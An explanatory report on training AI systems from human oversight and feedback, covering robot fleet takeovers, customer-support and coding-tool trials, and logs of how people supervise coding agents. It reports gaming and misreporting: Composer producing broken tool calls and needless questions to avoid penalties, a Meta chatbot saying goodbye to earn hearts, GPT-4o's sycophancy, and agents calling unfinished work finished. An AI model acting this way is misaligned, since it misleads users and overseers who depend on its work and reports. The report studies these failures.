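| Task | After demonstrations | After takeovers | After robots' own runs | Robots in final stage | People controlling remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
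| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Screwing a stool together | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
| Average | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

Takeovers account for about 45 of the 61 percentage points gained after the demonstrations. The final stage, the robots' own runs, looks more important when failures are counted instead. Takeovers removed 70 per cent of the failures that remained after the demonstrations, and the robots' own runs removed 86 per cent of the rest. Neither calculation gives a fixed share of the credit, because the stages depend on each other. After demonstrations alone, the robots packed the phone box in 2 of 120 attempts. A method that imitates successes would have had almost none to imitate if people had not first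 raised the policy's success rate to 79 per cent.

Takeovers on a single robot raised success from 35.8 to 85.8 per cent on the flowers and from 65.0 to 76.7 per cent on the T-shirt. On the three harder tasks, success stayed at 1.7 per cent for the phone box and fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent for the stool and from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent for the charger. The study suggests that the policy may have overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The policy may also have lost part of what it had learned, because this stage trained it only on actions from takeovers, whereas DAgger and Sirius also train on the original demonstrations. With four robots, success rose to 80.0 per cent on the stool and 59.2 per cent on the charger.

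Going from four robots to eight brought no further gain on either task, although it doubled success on the phone box from 32.5 to 65.0 per cent. With 16 robots, success on the stool fell back to 63.3 per cent, possibly because people could not watch and correct so many robots properly. The study did not test this explanation, and it notes that the data had also changed. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more data, and the results cannot separate the benefit of varied robots from that of more recordings.

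The number of robots needed in the final stage depended on the task. Four robots were enough to raise success on the charger from 60.0 to 90.0 per cent, and eight raised it on the T-shirt from 85.8 to 94.2 per cent. On the phone box, which started at 79.2 per cent, training on the robots' own runs lowered success to 50.8 per cent with four robots and 70.8 per cent with eight, but raised it to 86.7 per cent with 16 and 98.3 per cent with 96. The last figure is based on 120 attempts and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 94 to 99.5 per cent. That interval accounts for chance variation in the test attempts, but not for variation between training runs.

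### Filtering the moments around a takeover

The 96-robot team's software discarded part of the takeover data before training. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, about one second of movement. The software kept a 30-action sequence only if a person had supplied every action in it and the run had succeeded. It then dropped a fixed number of sequences from the start of each takeover, because people may hesitate or move abruptly while gaining control.

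A three-second takeover of 90 actions contains 61 overlapping sequences of 30 actions. If the software drops the first 15 sequences, the policy can train on the other 46. A takeover shorter than one second contains no complete sequence, so it adds no training data unless the run ends during it. Yet a quick nudge may be the best way to correct a movement that is nearly right.

During training, the software applied a second filter. The team had noticed that 5 to 10 per cent of the examples produced unusually large errors, meaning that the person's action was far from what the policy would have done. The filter left the worst of these out of each training step. *Learning from Fleet Experience* acknowledges that a large error does not show that the person was wrong. A skilled recovery from a rare situation would also differ greatly from the policy's choice, so the filter could remove some of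 the most useful examples.

These precautions suggest that a recorded takeover is poorer training material than an ordinary demonstration, especially near the handover. Sirius discards the robot's last two seconds before a takeover, and the 96-robot team discarded the person's first moments after it. Amin and colleagues also call intervening disruptive and say that even experts cannot make corrections of consistent quality, although RECAP tags every correction as positive.

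Discarding the handover removes the moments closest to the learner's own mistakes, which DAgger was designed to cover. A policy trained only on the later part of a takeover may learn how to finish a recovery but not how to begin one. The 96-robot team did not compare training with and without either filter, so the filters' effect on the 81 per cent average is unknown.

The filters also do not account for differences between operators. The six people who controlled the robots remotely succeeded at packing the phone box between 5 and 19 times out of 20, though all six succeeded at least 12 times out of 20 on each of the flower and charger tasks. A filter that treats every operator alike would discard as many opening movements from the best operator as from the worst, and keep the clumsy movements that followed.

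### Comparing corrections with the robots' own trials

The 96-robot team also tried two methods that kept using human corrections in the final stage. These and the fleet method started from the same policies, which had an average success rate of 81.0 per cent. A version of RECAP reached 85.8 per cent, and RLT, which trains a small adjustment to a fixed policy on a single robot, reached 85.0 per cent. The fleet method reached 97.3 per cent without further corrections.

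The amounts of data differed too much for this to show that corrections are the weaker source. For the phone box, RECAP had 458 new runs plus 978 from the takeover stage, and the team trained it for one round rather than several. RLT had about 40 runs. The 96 robots produced 9,834 runs in one day. The team had also changed parts of RECAP, so its result is not a fair test of the π\*0.6 recipe.

With little data, human corrections sometimes worked better than training on the robots' own runs. On the phone charger task, about 70 runs on one robot, with a person in control roughly 40 per cent of the time, raised RLT's success rate from 60.0 to 75.8 per cent. Training on the robots' own runs lowered the rate to 40.0 per cent with two robots, but outperformed RLT with four. On the stool task, RLT did not improve after about 100 runs with people in control 80 per cent of the time. The methods differ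 in too many ways to support a general rule, but a company with a handful of robots cannot count on the gains that the largest fleets achieved.

People also contributed to the gains from the robots' own runs. With 16 robots packing phone boxes, the team switched off the search for moments resembling failures and trained on randomly chosen successful runs instead. The success rate fell from 79.2 per cent before this stage to 64.2 per cent, whereas with the search it rose to 86.7 per cent. The search depends on operators marking which runs failed, so these one-word judgements helped direct training towards the robots' weak points, partly replacing takeovers.

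A better comparison would train two copies of the same policy with the same number of human hours, spent on takeovers for one copy and on marking runs and resetting scenes for the other. Neither the π\*0.6 experiments nor the 96-robot study did this. Their results support using takeovers to make a poor policy competent and using the robot's own runs to make a competent policy fast and reliable, but they do not establish when to switch.

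### What happens to the human workload

In the 96-robot study, people supplied between 40 and 75 per cent of the recorded frames in the data from the takeover stage, depending on the task, and between 2 and 21 per cent in the new data for RECAP. This drop is weak evidence that better policies needed less help, because it may partly reflect what the team chose to record. The earlier data contain only successful runs, while the later data include failures and runs that the team collected for a different purpose.

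In the final stage, operators no longer took over from the robots, but they still watched for danger, marked every run and reset every scene. The 96-robot session lasted nearly eight hours, with an hour for lunch, and the fleet finished about 24 runs a minute. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not report how many operators shared this work, so readers cannot calculate the human time per packed box or compare it with the time takeovers would have needed.

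The robots' idle time gives a rough idea of the burden. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any moment. Technical faults took up only 1.3 per cent of the fleet's time and, according to the study, resets interrupted robots far more often. The robots therefore probably spent much of their remaining idle time waiting for a person to put the phone, charger and manual back in place.

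*So You Think You Can Scale Up* (2024) describes a trade-off in robot learning, which needs human effort both for supervision and for designing the environment. Methods that reduce one often require more of the other. A factory might avoid the resets if a conveyor already brought the next box, but in a home somebody would have to unfold the laundry before the robot could practise again. Amin and colleagues say that their system still relies on people for marking, interventions and resets, and they report successful runs per hour without the operator time those runs required.

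A count of takeovers also wouldn't measure the strain of waiting for one. Operators may find it harder to stay alert when a robot fails once an hour than when it fails every minute. Neither the π\*0.6 paper nor the 96-robot study reports a measure of operator fatigue. Both relied on practised operators working for the project, and Amin and colleagues call theirs experts. Warehouse staff with a day's training might intervene later, correct less smoothly and disagree more about what counts as a success.

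The range of work is also narrow. The 96-robot study trained a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks on one model of robot. The π\*0.6 experiments covered laundry, coffee and boxes with one type of two-armed robot, although the boxes were for real packaging in a factory and the robot also folded laundry in a new home for over two hours. A person can check the end point of these tasks at a glance. But a tired operator could still mark a badly packed box as a success, and the fleet method would then train all the robots to copy the bad packing.

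## Production trials in customer support and coding tools

Companies have also trained models on what people do during real office work, and most report that the models improved. But they tested their own products, usually over days or weeks, and few of the tests separate the effect of the human input from that of other changes. The trials give better evidence that the kind of input matters. Deliberate annotation by trained staff produces detailed data slowly. Users' ordinary reactions provide far more data, but a model can learn to get good reactions without doing better work.

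### Annotation during support work at Airbnb

In the pilot Airbnb reported in October 2025, 40 support workers annotated more than 5,000 cases while they helped customers in the United States. They used a messaging channel where replies are due within hours, so they had time to annotate before answering. Each worker annotated about 11 cases a day. At that rate, all 40 together would have reached 5,000 cases in about 12 working days.

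Zhao and colleagues describe a repeating cycle.

1. A customer writes in. One model searches about 10,000 documents, another ranks the results, and a third drafts two replies.
2. The worker picks the better draft, records whether they used it and why, scores the documents behind it and flags any missing information.
3. A language model and a human reviewer compare these annotations with what the worker told the customer. For example, they would flag a worker who applied the cancellation policy but marked it as irrelevant.
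4. Software discards annotations that look unreliable.
5. Airbnb retrains all three models on the rest, tests them and puts them back to work.

Under the older method, annotators marked up logged and simulated conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. Each update took three months, compared with weeks in the new cycle.

The table shows how often reviewers found the annotations consistent with the reply the customer received.

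| Annotation | Offline | During live work |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft was better | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Whether the worker used a draft | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Whether the documents were relevant | 0.436 | 0.923 |

A worker who misunderstands the refund policy could give the customer the wrong answer, annotate the case to match, and still score perfectly, because the score measures consistency rather than accuracy.

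In a separate test on about 2,000 cases, workers used the same tool either before replying or after the conversation had ended. Document relevance scored about 95 per cent both ways, so the jump in the last row probably owes more to the better tool, or to workers having handled the cases themselves, than to annotating mid-conversation. Agreement on which draft was better was about 67 per cent both ways, close to the old offline figure, so the improvement in the first row may not be stable.

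Timing did matter when workers flagged missing information. Agreement was 76.5 per cent when they did so immediately and 63.9 per cent when they did so later, perhaps because by then they had forgotten what they had looked up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend asking about missing information straight away if customers can wait, and asking the other questions afterwards.

Training on the live annotations improved all three models.

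| Measure | Before | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

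Airbnb's headline figures, such as 11.7 per cent more relevant documents found and 8.4 per cent more helpful replies, compare the last column with the first. The offline annotations had already produced about half of the gain in relevant documents and 60 per cent of the gain in helpful replies. Citations remained poor throughout. An overlap of 0.134 is slightly less than the model would score if it and a person each cited four documents and had only one in common.

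The filter in step 4 may account for much of the remaining difference. It removed 14.3 per cent of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5 per cent for the drafting model. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off, the scores for finding, ranking and citing documents were 0.670, 0.394 and 0.112, the same as with offline annotations. If the offline data did not go through the same filter, filtering could explain the whole advantage of live annotation on these three measures.

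Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the preferred drafts that workers had also used, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137. A worker may like the sound of a draft but decide not to send it, and the record of what they sent captures part of that judgement.

The test cases favoured the new method because they were the most recent tenth of the live annotations. The models trained on the earlier nine tenths were tested on the kind of data they had learned from, while the models trained offline had learned from annotations made by a different procedure. Cases annotated by an independent group would have been a better check. There is some evidence from outside this test set. Workers preferred the retrained system's replies to the original's by 60 to 33 per cent, and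 their rate of using its suggestions rose by 4.5 per cent.

The benefit also depended on the model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the training on other models, helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a model with 3 billion weights, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. Companies that start with a strong model may therefore gain much less from the same annotations.

Airbnb reports that the annotating workers were about as productive as their colleagues. This is a little surprising, because the median times for the four kinds of annotation add up to nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day. The averages are higher even without the most extreme values, and suggest nearly two hours a day. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that workers might tire of annotating over a longer period, and the pilot was too short to test this.

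### Newer trials in customer support

The company T-Tech has since tested a system in which workers' corrections help determine how much the software does alone. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how T-Tech introduces it in stages.

The company first records support workers' clicks, form entries and messages, usually for at least a week, and trains a policy to imitate them. The policy then proposes actions during live cases. Steps that do not affect the customer can run automatically, but a worker must approve each message and each attempt to close the chat. A worker who rejects a proposal takes over and does the step correctly. As in DAgger, this gives the company a correction for a situation that the policy's own actions led to.

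The record of approvals and rejections also trains a second model, the critic, which estimates whether a worker would accept a proposed action. In the final stage, the system acts alone when the critic's score is above a threshold and otherwise calls a worker. A risk manager chooses the threshold. T-Tech might set it, for example, so that workers would have accepted at least 90 per cent of the actions that pass. If quality drops for one type of request, the system goes back to asking for approval on that type.

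T-Tech ran three A/B tests, randomly assigning customers to one version of the service or another. The figures are the average time a worker spent per customer.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Days | Worker time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone, then with automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227 to 139 seconds | −39% |
| Scripted chatbot, then automation | 77,000 | 32 | 125 to 105 seconds | −16% |
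| Worker confirms the final step, then no confirmation | 17,000 | 7 | 188 to 150 seconds | −20% |

For the last test, Borovkov and colleagues state a drop of 25 per cent, but their own times give 20.

The system completed 45 per cent of sessions without a worker. This includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, and the system counted a customer who came back later as a new session. Some customers who gave up may therefore appear as successes. The quality scoring was more careful. Trained evaluators graded 400 randomly chosen chats a day, with three scoring each chat, and found no significant difference between the versions. An average score can still hide a rare but serious mistake, such as changing the wrong customer's account.

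Because the customers were assigned at random, these tests are stronger evidence than Airbnb's that a whole system saves workers' time. They do not show how much the workers' corrections contributed, because no group used a version trained without them. In an offline test by Borovkov and colleagues, adding 40,000 corrections to 170,000 ordinary records raised the policy's accuracy from 14.9 to 25.7 per cent on cases where workers had rejected an earlier proposal. Its accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71 per cent.

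The rejections were also an unreliable sign of error. T-Tech's annotators examined samples from 9,370 rejected actions and estimated that 37 per cent had been acceptable. In those cases, workers had softened a message, added an emoji or made an optional check. Only 43 per cent of the rejections were clearly the model's fault. Others involved information unavailable to the software, such as a customer's photograph.

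This noise affected some training methods more than others. Training the model to imitate the correction worked, but training it to prefer the correction to the rejected action lowered its accuracy from 76 per cent to 70 per cent with one common method and 69 per cent with another. Borovkov and colleagues suggest that many pairs reflected a worker's taste, and that the model could also score well by favouring whichever action appeared most often among the corrections.

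*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another support system, in which workers help sort the software's mistakes as part of their job. When the software cannot resolve a case, it passes the case to a worker, who sees the failed reply next to up to 50 candidate answers from the company's help pages and marks the right one. If the right answer was ranked too low, the mark is used to train the ranking model. If it was near the top but the language model chose another, the mark can be used to create a preference pair. If no answer fits, somebody has to write one. The company runs old conversations through each update before using it.

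In Wu and colleagues' trial, training on preference pairs raised the number of conversations handled correctly from 173 to 181, out of 200 set aside for testing. The sample is small, but the result is the opposite of T-Tech's. This may be because Wu and colleagues had people and software check the failures before turning them into training pairs, whereas T-Tech used raw rejections.

After launch, reviewers judged the new system correct in 89.5 per cent of sampled sessions and the old one in 79.0 per cent. The two systems differ in how they search, apply rules and ask for clarification, so the gap reflects the whole redesign. The reported training runs used historical conversations, so the benefit of annotation during handovers remains untested.

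### Training on programmers' reactions at Cursor

Cursor does not ask its users for annotations. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key or ignores by continuing to type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example with rewards of 0.75 for acceptance and −0.25 for rejection, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

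Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its training calculation is valid only for data from the model's current version, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch how people react. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This helps programmers who find suggestions distracting, but it does not mean that the model wrote more of their code.

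*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), which reports tests in another production coding tool, found that filtering out weak suggestions increased the share of suggestions that programmers accepted but reduced the share of their code that the tool completed. This result supports measuring both rates.

Composer, Cursor's AI coding agent, performs longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that can release a new version every five hours. Each version has to pass automated tests before it reaches users.

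Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, and it attributes the improvements in the later Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Training on live use avoids having to guess how a real person would respond.

In an A/B test, the trained version's edits remained in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3 per cent faster. If these are relative changes and 10 in every 100 users had previously complained, about 9.7 would complain with the trained version. Cursor does not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. Part of the fall in complaints may have come from faster responses rather than better code.

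These measures can count bad output as a success. A support worker may send a draft unchanged, or a user may keep an edit, only because nobody has checked it. Most users react to Composer within an hour, but a security flaw might not surface for months. By then, many later versions would have been trained on the flawed edit as a success.

Tests of GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, suggest caution about short trials. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports four rounds of live A/B experiments on 14 candidate models. The second round showed that a candidate could match the existing models on offline tests, look fine in the live measurements and still not be ready for release. The problems included suggestions that appeared too often, code inserted in the wrong place and duplicated code.

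### What deliberate annotation adds

An Airbnb worker spends several minutes telling the company what was wrong with a draft and which document would have helped, while a user of Cursor's Tab presses one key. Cursor therefore gets far more data, covering a much wider range of people and tasks, but it has to guess at users' reasons. For example, a programmer may delete a good edit because a client has changed the specification, and the software could record the deletion as a failure.

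The programmer may also not know that the deletion trains the system. Someone who knows can slow down, give a reason or decline to judge a case they do not understand, but they also have more reason to slant their reactions than someone who does not know. For example, a worker whose annotations are under review might choose the answers that look consistent. T-Tech's workers are somewhere in between, because they know that they are reviewing the software's proposals, but the record combines their corrections with their personal style.

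Inferred reactions are most useful when the outcome is soon clear and matters a lot to the user, as when a program runs or crashes. They are much weaker evidence about things users cannot easily check. A customer who has just received a friendly but wrong answer about a refund may well rate it highly.

### Reward hacking with live users

Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad reward without doing better work. Both came from situations that Cursor's scoring rules had not covered properly.

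The first involved broken tool calls, which are invalid commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1, failing earns −1, and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of finishing. An honest attempt then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a broken call effectively earns 0 because it removes the attempt from the data. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. They fixed this by counting the calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.4 expected from an honest attempt.

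The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Over time it asked more questions and made fewer edits. Cursor could not penalize every question, because some requests are ambiguous. It noticed the falling edit rate in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable. Cursor does not say exactly how it changed the reward, or how many users had to answer needless questions in the meantime.

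Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training because real users complain when the work is not done, whereas a simulation just records a higher score. This is plausible for a broken tool call, but less convincing when the behaviour pleases people, as an experiment at Meta illustrates.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so they first trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one. They then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

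| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain was barely statistically significant, and the calculation treats prompts as independent, though one person may have sent many of them.

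The model learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving because of a pattern in the data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one exchange, the model said goodbye repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. The trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

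Han and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts. They could detect the problem because "bye" is easy to count and because they had a separate helpfulness score from trained annotators. Without that score, the version with the most hearts would have looked best.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

Approval from users can also encourage behaviour that is harder to count. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

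The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had thought this useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no test of the same update without the ratings, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure they caused. The episode is still good evidence that a developer's safeguards can miss this kind of failure.

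OpenAI's checks before release included automated tests, a trial by experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, but it was poorly suited to finding the problem because its measures included the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to get. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

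The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

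OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. This changes the role of expert testers, because one tester who can explain what is wrong may now outweigh thousands of positive user ratings.

Meta came to a similar view of user signals while developing chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users seldom rated a useful clarifying question but often rated the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ended, when flattery is common. The team used these predictions only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward, and relied mainly on trained annotators who compared replies.

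Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12, which reduced how much active users engaged by 2.9 per cent because its training had exploited errors in the reward model. The reward model had these errors even though trained annotators had made the comparisons it was trained on. It rated version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of cases drawn from user conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a very high rate as a warning and try to keep it below 65 per cent.

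Their live test revealed the failure because it measured something other than the reward. But engagement is also an imperfect target. A week-long test would record a success if a lonely user spent more time talking to a chatbot character, whether or not the conversations helped them.

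## Usage logs and surveys of people running AI agents

Usage logs record how people supervise AI agents in ordinary work, and they cover more people than trials like Cursor's, which measure whether people's reactions improved a model. In the largest set described here, from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users of a coding agent let it run without approval more often than beginners did, and they also interrupted it more often. A log shows that somebody stepped in, but not how closely they had been watching, whether they stopped the right thing, or what became of the work months later.

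### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Anthropic makes the Claude language models and Claude Code, an AI agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless they turn on auto-approve.

Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. People with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 per cent. A turn begins when Claude starts work on a message and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

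Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve every command can reject a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic calls a form of active monitoring. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the argument could still be right.

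The change of setting explains the whole rise in interruptions only if people interrupt far more under auto-approve. Suppose both kinds of session have the same number of turns, and users interrupt a share *a* of turns with auto-approve and *m* without it. Then

0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% and 0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9%,

which gives *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. Anthropic's post gives only the combined rate. If the real gap is smaller, something else must have contributed, and Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks. They are also unusual people. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published its figures on 18 February had averaged at least five sessions a day. Some of them may have worked differently from the start.

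Even if people are monitoring actively, frequent interruption does not show that they catch the right errors. Suppose an agent makes nine serious mistakes in 100 turns. A user who interrupts nine turns might stop all of the mistakes or none. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and these were the most common:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
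| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The first group comes closest to catching errors, but it includes people who were only adding information. If this group's share is the same among experienced users, those users interrupted for this reason in about 3 of every 100 turns. Finding out what they missed would require reviewing a sample of uninterrupted turns, but Anthropic says privacy constraints prevent it from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

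An uninterrupted turn is also ambiguous because the user may have read every command and found nothing wrong, or may have been doing something else. Approvals have the same problem, since a click looks the same whether the person read the request or approved it unread because they were tired of being asked.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic infers that people needed to step in less often. That is plausible, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded and would have missed errors that surfaced later. The fall does not contradict the rise among customers, because Anthropic tracked staff interventions per session over time but compared interrupted turns between beginner and experienced customers.

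### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also return control by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice of approaches (35 per cent). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21 per cent), to clarify a vague request (13 per cent), to ask for a password or other access (12 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent).

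Newer logs show the opposite pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5 per cent. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public code, who may write clearer requests than Anthropic's customers in general, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Neither team's count of questions shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

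Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents its customers had built. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87 per cent of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users who give agents more independence.

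These percentages could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript might contain a person's message only because the agent was moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may also review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

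About 8,000 of the sampled calls (0.8 per cent) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A risk manager would want to know how many of these a person had approved, which an average over all calls does not show.

### Objections after the agent has finished

Interruptions are a small part of how people correct coding agents. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users objected after about 46 per cent of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This rate was similar regardless of how much of the code the agent had written, but the security of the code varied with the agent's share.

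| Who wrote the code that users committed | Share of sessions | Agent's code that users kept | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25% | – | 0.12 |
| Person and agent | 34% | 56% | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 41% | 65% | 0.47 |

When the agent wrote almost everything, users objected about as often as in other sessions and kept more of its code, but the rate of security warnings was more than three times as high as when users and the agent shared the writing. This supports the more sceptical reading of Anthropic's figures, because people can correct an agent constantly and still let flaws through. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the warnings came from a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, and some may be false alarms. The projects people hand over entirely may also be of a kind more prone to such flaws.

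Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for users' objections. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The search found 16,118 episodes in which an objection revealed that the agent had departed from what the user asked for or meant. The agent had broken an explicit rule in 38 per cent of episodes, misread the user's intention in 27 per cent, and misreported its own work in 23 per cent, for example by calling an unfinished task finished. An episode could fall into more than one group.

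Misreporting is a particular problem for supervisors who have stopped approving each step, because they rely more on the agent's account of what it did. Broken rules are a problem for coaches because some agents kept ignoring an instruction after repeated objections, and problems tended to persist across neighbouring sessions on the same project. Telling an agent what it did wrong may therefore have little lasting effect unless somebody changes its standing instructions or its training.

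Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9 per cent of the 16,118 episodes, or about 1,500. Of those resolutions, 91 per cent required an explicit correction from the user. Where no resolution was visible, the user may have fixed the code by hand, given up or moved on. The study also classed 90 per cent of episodes as costing users effort or trust without doing irreversible damage. This is weak evidence that serious damage is rare, because the language model agreed with human experts on severity only 64 per cent of the time, and the chats show only damage that somebody mentioned.

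The method finds only errors that a user noticed and complained about in the chat. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of such episodes fell over time. Agents may have improved, but the rate would also have fallen if users had checked less carefully.

### Inferring competence from conversations

A supervisor's ability to recognise a mistake depends on what they know about the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) tries to estimate this from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it, which fits the supervisor's role.

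Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, so an accountant who knew what a script had to check could count as an expert without being able to program. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and one from an expert to about 12. A session counted as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as a passing test or committed code. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 per cent.

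These differences remained when Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value, subject, month and type of user. However, the measure of expertise is partly circular. It was based partly on whether the user corrected Claude more often than the reverse, so a session that went badly could itself make the user look inexperienced. Verified success also depends on what the tests cover and what the user accepts. An expert and a novice could both commit a program with the same hidden flaw, and Anthropic says it cannot observe what happened to the code afterwards.

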